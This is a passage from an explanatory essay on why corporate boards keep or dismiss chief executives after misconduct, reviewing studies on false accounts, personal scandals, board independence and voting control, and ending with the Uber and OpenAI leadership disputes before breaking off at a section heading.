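This calculation includes only harm to the company. Suppose that further misconduct would cost the public $10 billion but the company only $200 million in fines. If the chance of further misconduct is 30%, the company's expected loss is $60 million, so a board facing a $500 million replacement cost would keep the chief executive. Including the public's losses raises the expected harm to about $3 billion, six times the cost of replacement.

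Harm to other people counts in the board's calculation when it also costs the company money, as much of the harm from false accounts does. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated what companies lose when investors learn of the misrepresentation. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputational loss is the future profit a company loses because customers, suppliers and lenders offer it worse terms or go elsewhere. At those rates, a chief executive who inflated the company's value by a further $650 million would cost it about $2 billion in penalties and reputation, the figure in the opening example.

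Companies that depended more on the trust of the people they dealt with suffered more damage to their reputations. Strangers who are harmed, such as the neighbours of a polluting plant, usually do no business with the company that they could withdraw, so they can penalize it only through courts, regulators or publicity.

A low chance of exposure also lowers the company's expected loss. If only a third of frauds are exposed, as Dyck and colleagues estimated, a 30% chance of further fraud means about a 10% chance of a loss from exposure. The expected loss falls from $600 million to $200 million, and the same board would now keep the chief executive. A director who reasoned this way about a known fraud would breach the Caremark duty, but directors who only suspect fraud still have an incentive to keep the chief executive.

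Boards sometimes dismiss chief executives over harm to employees, customers or the public, but not consistently. Daniel Zyung, a management professor at the University of Houston, argues in Bauer College of Business' *When a CEO Scandal Isn't a Dealbreaker* that boards often react differently to the same harm depending on the chief executive's style. In his view, boards are more likely to dismiss one known for good relationships, because the harm seems to contradict that style. If he is right, the decision depends partly on how much the harm surprises the directors.

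### Personal scandals and financial ones

Aaron Hill of the University of Florida, Michael Nalick of the University of Denver and their colleagues compared personal and financial scandals in *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025). Their sample of listed companies from 1997 to 2020 contained 59 cases of personal misconduct and 324 of financial misconduct, according to Greenhalgh's *Personal Scandals Sink CEOs More Often Than Financial Misconduct* (2025). The personal cases included inappropriate relationships, drug and alcohol incidents, domestic violence, false credentials and derogatory speech. The financial cases included corrections of published accounts.

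The University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal* gives the best-known result in its headline. The article's text instead says that chief executives are five times likelier to be fired for personal misconduct. This can't be a simple ratio of dismissal rates. Nalick writes in the University of Denver's *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows* that roughly half of chief executives survive a financial scandal, so a dismissal rate five times as high would be about 250%.

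The figure is probably a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of chief executives dismissed divided by the number kept. After a financial scandal the odds are about one to one. If they are five to one after a personal scandal, boards dismissed about 83% of the chief executives, or 49 of the 59. On that reading, a chief executive is about three times as likely to keep the job after a financial scandal as after a personal one (50% against 17%).

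Hill's explanation is that a chief executive can blame false accounts on somebody else. "With personal misconduct, there's no excuse," he said. A board that confirms false accounts may still doubt that the chief executive knew of them, but once it confirms a hidden relationship, it knows who was responsible. Nalick also points to publicity, since personal scandals make easy news stories.

Good results helped chief executives survive financial scandals but gave them little protection after personal ones. McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook although its share price had doubled under him. Hewlett-Packard forced out Mark Hurd in 2010 after a harassment allegation, although he had a reputation for turning the company round. The company said he had broken its standards of business conduct but not its harassment policy. Its shares fell nearly 10% immediately and more than 40% within a year, though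 other decisions during that time also affected the price.

Boards were also more likely to promote an insider after a personal scandal and to hire an outsider after a financial one. Promoting an insider signals to investors that the trouble lay with one person. An insider is also usually quicker to find and already knows the business, so personal scandals may be easier to resolve by dismissal.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the two kinds of case become public. A company has to publish corrected accounts whether or not it dismisses anyone. It has no general duty to announce an affair, and the public often learns of one only because the chief executive has been forced out. Boards that discovered a relationship and quietly kept the chief executive are missing from the 59 cases, which makes dismissal look more common than it is. Cline and colleagues started from public accusations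 against executives of all ranks and found that boards removed only about a quarter of the accused.

The word "fraud" in the headline also overstates what some of the chief executives who kept their jobs had done, because the study counted misconduct at their companies.

### Who keeps the job after false accounts

Beneish and colleagues studied 427 American companies that had intentionally misstated their accounts and corrected them between 1993 and 2007. For each company, they identified the chief executive in charge during the misstatement, who was not always the one in office when the company announced the correction. They checked whether the board had removed that person over the misstatement.

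Boards kept 244 of the 427 chief executives, or 57%. Those they dismissed left an average of two and a half months after the announcement. The 244 include 14 founders who resigned as chief executive. They count as kept because they had also chaired the board and stayed on it, and the researchers call such resignations window dressing.

The table shows how often boards dismissed chief executives with and without certain features, calculated from the published breakdown of the two groups.

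| Feature | Companies with it | Dismissed with it | Dismissed without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC enforcement action | 139 | 66% | 32% |
| Shareholder lawsuit over the accounts | 235 | 54% | 30% |
| Another executive on the board who also sat on an outside board | 59 | 66% | 39% |
| Share returns in the bottom fifth of the industry before the misstatement | 85 | 55% | 40% |
| Share returns in the top tenth of the industry before the misstatement | 43 | 26% | 45% |
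| Chief executive founded the company | 149 | 30% | 50% |
| Chief executive and outside directors both sold unusually many shares | 136 | 35% | 47% |

Most of this fits the decision rule. Boards dismissed chief executives more often when a regulator or a lawsuit made it harder to keep them, and when a replacement was easier to find. An executive director whom another company has also chosen for its board is a plausible successor, and such a director took over in 15 of the 39 dismissals at companies that had one.

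The evidence that an outstanding record protects chief executives from dismissal is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers controlled for all the other factors at once, a poor record raised the chance of dismissal by 17 percentage points, but an outstanding one had no statistically clear effect. Only 43 chief executives had an outstanding record, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

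Founders were 21 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs even after these adjustments. This may be because they know things about the company that no successor could learn quickly, or because they own so many shares that directors are afraid to oppose them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Leone and Liu had earlier found that boards sometimes protected a founder by blaming the finance chief. Across the 427 companies, 63% of finance chiefs left, including nearly half of those at companies that kept their chief executive.

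### Directors who sold alongside the chief executive

At 136 of the companies, both the chief executive and the outside directors sold more of their own shares than usual while the false accounts were inflating the price, or in the year before. Beneish and colleagues measured this by comparing each group's net share sales with those of the previous two years. They took the selling by both groups as a sign that the directors trusted the chief executive, who was giving them information.

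After adjusting for the other factors, boards at these companies were 15 percentage points more likely to keep the chief executive. The effect appeared in the less severe cases, where directors had room to choose. In those cases, 19% of chief executives lost their jobs if both had sold, compared with 36% if they had not. In the most severe cases, joint selling made no significant difference, probably because a board facing enforcement, a lawsuit and a collapsing share price had little choice but to dismiss the chief executive.

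The researchers call the pattern "collusive abnormal selling", which sounds like an accusation, but they identify it only from the timing of trades. Directors may have sold because the price was high, or because they saw the chief executive selling. They then had a reason to avoid a dismissal that might draw regulators' attention to their own trades. Any of these could explain the result even if the directors did not know that the accounts were false. The result does show that directors' finances were associated with leniency, and social ties to the chief executive may work in the same way.

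### Why studies of false accounts disagree

Other research has found very different results for managers after false accounts. *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud* (Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff, 1999) found that companies suspected of or charged with fraud did not have unusually high turnover among senior managers or directors. Turnover was somewhat higher in a simple comparison, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other features of the companies. Companies caught in fraud are often doing badly, and companies doing badly change managers more often anyway.

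Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2005), in *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting*, found the opposite. They matched companies that announced corrections to their accounts in 1997 or 1998 with companies of similar size and industry whose managers were of similar age. Within 24 months, 60% of the correcting companies had lost at least one top manager, against 35% of the others. The 25-point difference is a better measure of the correction's effect than the 60%, because ordinary retirements and job changes explain the rest.

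The highest figure comes from *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department had identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs, and their companies had explicitly fired most of them. Beneish and colleagues give the figure for chief executives as 88%. More than a quarter of the 2,206 faced criminal charges and penalties.

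In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) studied 237 severe cases from 2003 to 2015 and found that companies fired only 39% of the perpetrators when the misconduct came out.

| Study | Whose jobs | When measured | Share who lost them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Senior managers and directors at companies accused of fraud | After the fraud came out | No clear excess over other companies |
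| Desai and colleagues | At least one top manager at companies correcting accounts | Within 24 months | 60%, against 35% at matched companies |
| Beneish and colleagues | Chief executive in charge during an intentional misstatement | Mostly from 6 months before the announcement to 12 months after | 43% |
| Karpoff and colleagues | People named as responsible by the authorities | By the end of enforcement | 93% |
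| Amiram and colleagues | Perpetrators in severe cases | When the misconduct came out | 39% |

The studies differ most in whom they followed. Karpoff and colleagues counted people whom the authorities had named, while Beneish and colleagues counted every chief executive in charge during a misstatement, including some who had no part in it. Suppose 100 companies had false accounts, and the chief executive was responsible at 40 of them. If boards removed 88% of those 40 and 8% of the other 60, they would remove 40 chief executives in all. For the same decisions, a study of the responsible chief executives would report a removal rate of 88%, and a study of all 100 would report 40%. The 8% is the rate that Hennes, Leone and Miller found after innocent accounting errors, compared with 49% after irregularities.

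Timing matters almost as much, because an enforcement case can last for years and people leave their jobs in the meantime for many reasons. If 12.4% of chief executives leave each year, as in the Strategy& data for 2012–16, nearly half of any group will have left after five years. The SEC can also end a career without any decision by the board, by barring someone from running listed companies. The 93% therefore shows that people whom the authorities catch rarely keep their positions, but it is weak evidence that boards act on their own judgment.

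Amiram and colleagues measured dismissals when the news broke, before much of that could happen. Their 39% is also low because they excluded anyone under criminal investigation from their SEC cases, which removed nine of the 116 people identified. Of their 237 cases, 200 came from class actions and corrections with the worst share price falls, where no authority had necessarily decided who was to blame.

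A study that starts counting departures too late can miss dismissals. Companies often investigate for months before they announce a correction, and the board may remove the chief executive during that time. A researcher who looks up the chief executive on the day of the announcement then finds the successor and records no dismissal. A study can also count departures that are unrelated to a correction. At Boston Scientific, a medical device company, the founder Peter Nicholas stepped down as chief executive about four months after a government list recorded a correction. A study that matched departures to the list would count his as a consequence, but Karpoff and colleagues found no evidence of a connection. The false accounts came from a Japanese subsidiary, and the SEC took no disciplinary action against anyone.

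Together, the studies suggest that roughly 40% to 50% of chief executives at companies with intentionally false accounts are dismissed in the first year or so, and that a far higher share of those named by the authorities leave. The trend over time is less clear. Beneish and colleagues found that dismissals became rarer between 1993 and 2007, perhaps because later misstatements were milder. Gao, Guo and Yao (2024), in *CEO Dismissals and Financial Restatements*, found that restatements made dismissal more likely at S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2018, and that the effect was stronger in recent years.

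Keeping a culpable manager also affects managers at other companies, who can see what happened. Amiram and colleagues compared each perpetrator's gains from pay and share sales with their fines, lost earnings and the fall in the value of their shares. The average perpetrator gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million. But about a quarter came out ahead even after discovery, and companies had fired only 7% of those. Discouraging dishonesty at other companies doesn't benefit the board that dismisses a manager, so the board leaves this out of its decision too.

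### Whether boards overestimate the cost of firing

In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the finance economist Lucian Taylor tried to infer the replacement cost from boards' decisions. In his model, directors learn a chief executive's ability by watching the company's profits, and they dismiss the person once the expected gain from a better one exceeds the cost of the change. Taylor then asked how high that cost must be to produce as few dismissals as boards actually make. He found that the average board behaved as if replacing its chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million.

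He attributed most of that amount to the chief executive's hold over the board and only a minor part to real losses for shareholders. He estimated that removing this hold would raise shareholder value by about 3%. Suppose that replacing a chief executive would truly cost a company $50 million, but its directors act as if it would cost $200 million. If they see a 30% chance that keeping the chief executive will lose the company $500 million, the expected loss is $150 million. That is enough to justify dismissal, but the directors keep the chief executive because it is less than $200 million.

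Taylor's model concerns poor ability, not dishonesty, and the $200 million estimate depends on how many departures count as dismissals. Jenter and Lewellen argue in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* that researchers usually count too few. They estimated how often chief executives leave when results are very good, and assumed that any departures above that rate happened because results were worse. If 8% left each year at the best-performing companies and 14% elsewhere, for example, they would attribute the extra six points to performance, whatever reasons the companies had announced.

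By this method, close to half of all departures resulted from poor performance, compared with the 20% that earlier studies had classed as forced. Supposedly voluntary departures, especially of chief executives aged 60 or over, were much more common after poor results. If boards remove more chief executives than Taylor's data showed, they probably behave as if firing one costs less than $200 million.

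Jenter and Lewellen also found that forced departures and departures caused by performance rose around corporate scandals, but departures unrelated to performance did not. They suggest that a scandal either lowers the directors' opinion of a chief executive or puts them under more pressure to remove one who was already underperforming. Under either explanation, scandals mostly lead to dismissal at companies whose results were not good enough to protect the chief executive. Hill and colleagues found the same for financial misconduct but not for personal misconduct. The findings are compatible if most of the scandals Jenter and Lewellen studied concerned the business rather than the chief executive's private life.

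## Which features of a board make it more likely to act

Researchers usually judge a board by how readily it dismisses a chief executive after bad results. They can study this across thousands of companies because results are public, while misconduct often isn't. Suppose one kind of board forces out 2% of chief executives after a good year and 5% after a bad one, while another kind forces out 3% after either. Only the first kind responds to results. A board that tolerates poor results might still act against a liar, so most of this evidence is only indirectly about untrustworthy chief executives.

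### Independent directors

Independent directors have a reason to be strict, because a reputation for good judgment can bring them seats on other boards. But outsiders find it hard to check on a chief executive, and they usually own few shares in the company, so they gain little from the effort. Theory alone therefore doesn't show whether adding independent directors makes a board stricter. A simple comparison of companies doesn't show it either, because independent directors may prefer to join boards that are already strict.

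Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, got round this problem by studying companies that had little choice about changing their boards. In 2003 the two main American stock exchanges adopted rules on independent boards and committees, which many companies already met. Guo and Masulis matched companies that had not complied at the end of 2001 with similar companies in the same industry that had, and compared the two groups before and after the rules took effect. Changes that affected all listed companies, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, should have affected both groups alike.

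Before the rules, when the share return of a company without an independent majority on its board fell from the top quarter of the sample to the bottom quarter, the yearly chance that its chief executive would be forced out rose by 1.5 percentage points. After the rules, that increase grew by 2.4 points more than it did at companies that already complied. At companies without a fully independent nominating committee, the increase was 1.7 points before the rules, and it grew by 2.0 points more than at companies that already complied. The rules on audit and compensation committees made no significant difference.

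The nominating committee matters because it decides who joins the board and who stays on it. When the chief executive has no part in those decisions, directors need not fear losing their seats for asking hard questions, and the chief executive cannot pick friends who meet the legal definition of independence. The effect of making the committee independent was larger at companies where the chief executive had previously sat on it. The effect also appeared at companies that already had an independent majority and lacked only the independent committee. This helps to separate the effects of the two rules, because 95% of companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee.

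The gains were large relative to the earlier figures but small in absolute terms, and even the stricter boards kept most chief executives after a bad year. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. Other research on the same reforms found that boards dominated by independent directors became less likely to remove a chief executive for poor results.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

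A director can meet the legal definition of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) classifies directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. In its data on S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted. About a third were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office, so about half of the independent directors were co-opted.

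Coles and colleagues found that poor share returns were less likely to lead to a chief executive's dismissal when more of the board was co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office. When the co-opted share rose by one standard deviation, from 47% to 79%, the link between poor returns and dismissal weakened by almost two thirds, and on a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. The overall share of independent directors had no significant effect, and co-opted independent directors seemed no stricter than other co-opted directors. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also better paid.

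The weakness of these estimates is that they count any departure before the age of 60 as forced. This includes a chief executive who left at 57 for a better job but not one whom the board fired at 62. The estimates also link a more co-opted board with more departures overall, which is odd if co-opted directors protect the chief executive. The age rule may be part of the reason, because it counts someone who chooses to retire at 57 after twelve years in charge as forced out, and by then most of the directors have usually joined during that person's tenure.

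The finding is also hard to reconcile with Guo and Masulis, because both teams used the same change in exchange rules. Companies without an independent majority had to recruit new directors, and any who joined under the sitting chief executive counted as co-opted. Coles and colleagues treated this as an increase in co-option that the companies had not chosen, and still found mostly signs of weaker oversight. Guo and Masulis found that these boards became stricter. One possible explanation is that the new rules also took the choice of directors away from the chief executive. The measure of co-option counts a director recruited by an independent committee in 2005 the same as one the chief executive picked informally in 1998, though the first may owe the chief executive much less.

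Co-opted boards may also weaken discipline from outside. They adopt more defences against hostile takeovers, according to Miah (2025), and a hostile buyer is one of the few outsiders who can replace a chief executive the board protects. However, *The bright side of co-opted boards* links such boards with more innovation, which it attributes to managers taking more risks on new products when failure is less likely to cost them their jobs. A board can have good reasons to be patient with poor results, but those reasons don't apply to dishonesty.

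### Appointment ties and fraud

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied dishonesty directly, using data on 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006. They found 309 cases of alleged fraud in which the chief executive was a named respondent. For each company they calculated the fraction of directors, and of the four most senior executives below the chief executive, appointed during the chief executive's tenure. They expected people who owed their position to the chief executive to be more willing to go along with wrongdoing and less willing to report it. But these ties could also reduce fraud, since close colleagues might notice it sooner or warn a chief executive who was about to break a law by accident.

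Their results supported the first view. Long (2015) reports in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* that fraud was 19% more likely when the whole board had joined under the chief executive than when none of it had, and any fraud was 14% less likely to be detected. The same comparison for the four senior executives showed that fraud was 20% more likely and detection 12% less likely.

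Together, these two effects barely change the number of frauds that become public. Suppose that 10% of companies whose boards have no co-opted directors commit fraud and a third of those frauds come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for companies in general.

| Per 100 companies | No directors appointed under the chief executive | All directors appointed under the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
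| Companies committing fraud | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Frauds that come to light | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Frauds that stay hidden | 6.7 | 8.5 |

An investor who counted scandals would see almost no difference between the two kinds of board, although the second would have over a quarter more hidden fraud. Nobody can observe hidden fraud, so Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of detection together. The main reason for caution is that when scandal counts barely differ, the conclusion depends on the model separating those two chances correctly.

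One of their checks used the deaths of directors and executives, which open up positions for reasons unrelated to fraud, and the link held. They also found that boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after a fraud came out if more of the leadership had been appointed during that person's tenure. Long objects that even the large accounting frauds that surfaced as late as 2006 had begun before Sarbanes-Oxley, so the effect may be weaker today.

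According to a summary of an earlier draft, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), an independent audit committee was the only standard safeguard that offset the effect. In Guo and Masulis's study, the audit committee made no difference to dismissals over poor results. This fits its duties, because it oversees the accounts and so has a better chance of catching false ones than of judging strategy.

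Ties from school, earlier jobs or social clubs had no significant effect on fraud or its detection. Khanna and colleagues suggest that such ties create less loyalty than an appointment does. But they may matter in other ways. In Nguyen's *Does the Rolodex Matter?* (2012, summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, 2020), chief executives who shared social networks with some of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. *CEO Connectedness and Firm Transparency* (2024) links a chief executive's ties to audit committee members with less transparent companies. A board that relies on its audit committee should therefore ask about its members' ties to the chief executive, as well as whether they meet the exchange's definition of independence.

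### One person as both chair and chief executive

The chair of a board usually sets the agenda, runs the meetings and decides with the company's staff what material the directors receive beforehand. When the chief executive is also the chair, a director who wants to discuss the chief executive's conduct may have to ask that person for time on the agenda. A separate chair can call the other directors and arrange a meeting without management.

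Karlsson and colleagues found that ethical lapses accounted for 24% of dismissals among chief executives who also chaired the board and 17% among those who did not. They concluded that holding both jobs makes misconduct more likely, though the gap could also mean that boards with a combined chair and chief executive are readier to act on misconduct. Gary Neilson, a principal at Strategy&, said that companies with a separate chair may prevent problems or catch them early, according to the Daily Herald's *Yes, more CEOs are getting forced out for ethics violations*.

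The two percentages are shares of dismissals, so they cannot show which reading is right. They would differ even if misconduct and the board's response to it were identical in both groups, as long as dismissals for other reasons were rarer among chief executives who also chaired the board. Suppose that, in a large group of companies with a separate chair, boards dismiss 17 chief executives for ethical lapses and 83 for other reasons. In an equally large group with combined roles, boards dismiss 17 for ethical lapses and 54 for other reasons. Ethical lapses then account for 17% of dismissals in the first group and 24% in the second.

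There is some evidence that boards are less likely to remove a chief executive who is also chair. Goyal and Park (2002) found that boards responded significantly less to poor performance when one person held both jobs. Coles and colleagues found no difference in how boards responded to results, but chief executives who were also chair had about a third the odds of leaving before 60 that other chief executives had. Either finding would mean fewer dismissals for ordinary reasons, which would raise the share of dismissals that are for ethical lapses.

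A dismissal may also result from a board's own failure. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, found that shareholders later withheld votes from outside directors involved in forced departures that stemmed from the board's poor oversight, but not from those involved in other forced departures.

Boards do not choose at random which chief executives also become chair, so the effect of combining the roles is hard to isolate. *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO-chair duality* (Jayaraman, 2021) treats the combined role as something that a chief executive and a board bargain over, and cites a review that found no consensus on whether it helps or harms companies. FCLTGlobal's *CEO tenure is more important than the CEO-chair debate* also found no significant difference in long-term returns on capital. However, people who hold both jobs stay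 longer, which matters more than average returns to a board facing an untrustworthy chief executive.

### Inside information and the power to use it

The best evidence on what directors know, and what they do about it, comes from private equity. Private-equity funds buy large stakes in companies and take seats on their boards, so their directors stand to gain or lose from how well the company is run. *Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2012) followed 473 companies in 19 formerly communist countries, most of them in Eastern Europe. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had invested in the funds that backed these companies, and twice a year its staff wrote confidential reports on each one, including what directors thought of the chief executive and why anyone had left.

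When the funds first invested, the law in these countries let only a shareholders' meeting remove a chief executive. Later, 13 countries gave boards that power. In the five years before the change, boards and shareholders fired chief executives in 3.2% of company-years. The rate rose to 13.3% in the year of the change and averaged about 9% afterwards. Directors complained of the chief executive's incompetence in roughly 7% of company-years both before and after the change, so the jump came from the new power and not from a sudden loss of confidence. In five other countries, boards could take on the power only if shareholders amended the company's charter. No company there amended its charter, and firings did not rise.

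When deciding whether to fire a chief executive, directors relied more on their impression of the person than on results. A chief executive whom directors judged incompetent was 30.6 percentage points more likely to be fired the following year, compared with an average firing rate of 6.8%. A one-step drop on a five-point scale of performance against budget raised the likelihood by 8.5 points. Nearly half the time that directors first called a chief executive incompetent, the company had just met or beaten its targets. Directors did not fire chief executives for bad luck or honest mistakes.

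Once boards had the legal power to dismiss chief executives, judgments of incompetence carried more than twice as much weight in their decisions, while the weight of results did not change. Cornelli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of proving impressions. Anyone can check a missed budget, but a director cannot easily convey an impression to shareholders who have never dealt with the chief executive. The same would apply to much evidence of dishonesty, such as two directors hearing different versions of the same story. If so, being able to act without persuading outsiders helps a board even more when it suspects dishonesty.

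That is an inference, because the study contains few cases of dishonesty. Directors complained of self-dealing, such as false invoices, at only seven companies. When the researchers grouped these with complaints of laziness, lax cost control and empire-building, they found no significant rise in firings. They credit the funds with preventing most such behaviour, since managers at these companies could usually get rich only if the investors did.

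Better-informed boards sometimes dismiss chief executives less often. Cornelli and Karakaş (2013), in *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, studied companies that private-equity funds had taken off the stock market. After the buyout, chief executives lost their jobs less often, and their departures depended less on recent performance. This pattern was stronger where the funds were more closely involved, and operating performance improved. Directors who know why results are poor can give a chief executive more time, so a low dismissal rate can indicate either a weak board or a well-informed one.

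### How successful chief executives weaken their boards

The chief executive helps to shape the board, which complicates all these comparisons. In 1998 the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach published a model of how this happens, and Guo and Masulis use it to explain why an independent board tolerates less from a chief executive. In the model, directors do not know how able the chief executive is, but they see the company's results and can then choose to look more closely. Independent directors are more willing to make that effort.

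Assessing a chief executive closely is valuable because directors can replace one who turns out to be poor. Suppose a chief executive of known ability is worth 100 to the company, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140. If the board never checks which it has, the newcomer is also worth 100 on average. A board that checks can keep the 140 and replace the 60 with another newcomer, worth 100 on average. This raises the expected value to 120, before the costs of checking and of changing leader. A board willing to check therefore has more reason to try someone new after bad results.

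After good results, directors come to think the chief executive is better than a likely successor, so the chief executive can ask for more pay, or for directors who will check less, in return for staying. A run of success thus produces a less independent board, and the board watches the chief executive least when a good replacement is hardest to find. American boards do become slightly less independent the longer a chief executive stays, but most change little from one year to the next.

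The model suggests a more innocent explanation for the findings on co-opted boards. Directors may tolerate a bad year because earlier good years, which also brought in the friendly directors, taught them that the chief executive is able. However, the model assumes the results are real. A chief executive who falsifies them gains the same bargaining power as one who earned them, and can use it to bring in directors who are less likely to discover the fraud.

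Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that shareholders can be better off when the board monitors the chief executive less strictly. Directors also advise the chief executive, and they can give good advice only if they know what is going on. A chief executive who tells the board about a struggling project gets better help with it, but also gives the directors a reason to step in. The chief executive may therefore tell a strict board less.

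This is a good argument about honest chief executives with awkward news. Someone committing fraud has no reason to confess it to a friendly board, since the board's advice would not help with the fraud. Khanna and colleagues also found that fraud was harder to detect where more directors had joined under the chief executive, which is further evidence against friendliness here. A board can get some of the benefits of both friendliness and scrutiny by letting most directors advise while an independent audit committee, with its own access to staff and auditors, does the checking.

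### Voting control

None of these features helps much if the chief executive can replace the directors. Many founders keep that power through dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than public shareholders get. Commonly, the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so a founder who owns more than one eleventh of the shares (about 9.1%) has a majority of the votes.

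American stock exchanges exempt a company from the rules on independent board majorities and on nominating and compensation committees if one person or group holds most of the votes. The reforms that made other boards stricter therefore do not apply to the companies where the chief executive is already hardest to remove.

In Cornelli and colleagues' seven cases of suspected self-dealing, boards fired two of the chief executives, one bankrupted his company, and one was eventually cleared. The other three could not be fired because they were majority shareholders. Masulis, Wang and Xie found in 2009 that chief executives of American dual-class companies were paid more, and made more acquisitions that lost value for shareholders, when the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership was wider.

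A chief executive is easier to dismiss when someone else holds voting control. Before the legal changes in Eastern Europe, funds that owned a majority of a company were more likely than minority owners to fire a chief executive they thought incompetent. At Market Basket, the chief executive's sisters held a majority, which let them rebuild the board that eventually dismissed him.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, shows what investors can do when a founder has strong but incomplete control. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote publicly that managers had dismissed her complaints of sexual harassment. The board hired a law firm, whose team was led by former US attorney general Eric Holder, and in June it adopted all the firm's recommendations, including one to consider reassigning some of the duties of Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive. Kalanick announced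 a leave of absence, and the board did not dismiss him.

A week later, five large investors sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign. One of them was Benchmark, a venture capital firm with a partner on the board. Press reports put the five investors' combined share of the votes at about 40%, which was not enough to remove him, and he and his allies were thought to hold more. But Uber was still privately owned and losing billions of dollars a year, so it would need to raise more money, and a public fight with its main backers would have made that harder. Kalanick resigned within hours but kept his seat on the board.

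The fight over control of the board continued after he left as chief executive. In August Benchmark sued him, alleging that he had hidden misconduct from investors in 2016 when they gave him the right to fill three extra board seats. He called the suit baseless. In September he filled two of the seats, which Uber said was a surprise. The directors then agreed to give every share one vote as part of a large investment by the Japanese group SoftBank. When that deal closed in January 2018, Benchmark dropped its suit, so no court ruled on the allegations.

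## OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Uber's investors forced out a founder whom the board had not dismissed. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and took him back four days later under pressure from staff and investors. Altman had no voting control. OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so no investor could vote the directors out.

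The founders started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 to make sure that artificial general intelligence, a better-than-human form of AI, would benefit humanity. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm that could raise money, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023. The nonprofit's board governed both. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI.

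Three of the board's six members were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security.

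Much of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, and asked the court to remove both men from their jobs. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misled his board.

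The witnesses testified under oath, but most had a personal stake in how the story was told. Altman was a defendant. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, have since founded AI companies. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

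### What the directors had heard

The directors dismissed Altman over more than one incident. Toner testified that they spoke of "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said these discussions began when Sutskever confided his own concerns. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said senior managers had also raised concerns. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

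Some of the complaints were about information that the directors said Altman should have given them. Toner testified that she first heard of ChatGPT's release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened "without any semblance of board communication". In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI had described his ownership as temporary.

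Other complaints came from executives. Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had at times deceived her, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Sutskever said Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

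Altman disputed this account, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that jealousy among colleagues might have led to the dismissal.

A manager who dislikes conflict may also give contradictory accounts by agreeing with whoever is in the room, without planning to deceive anyone. Directors still could not rely on what such a manager told them, which was McCauley's complaint.

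### A 52-page memo

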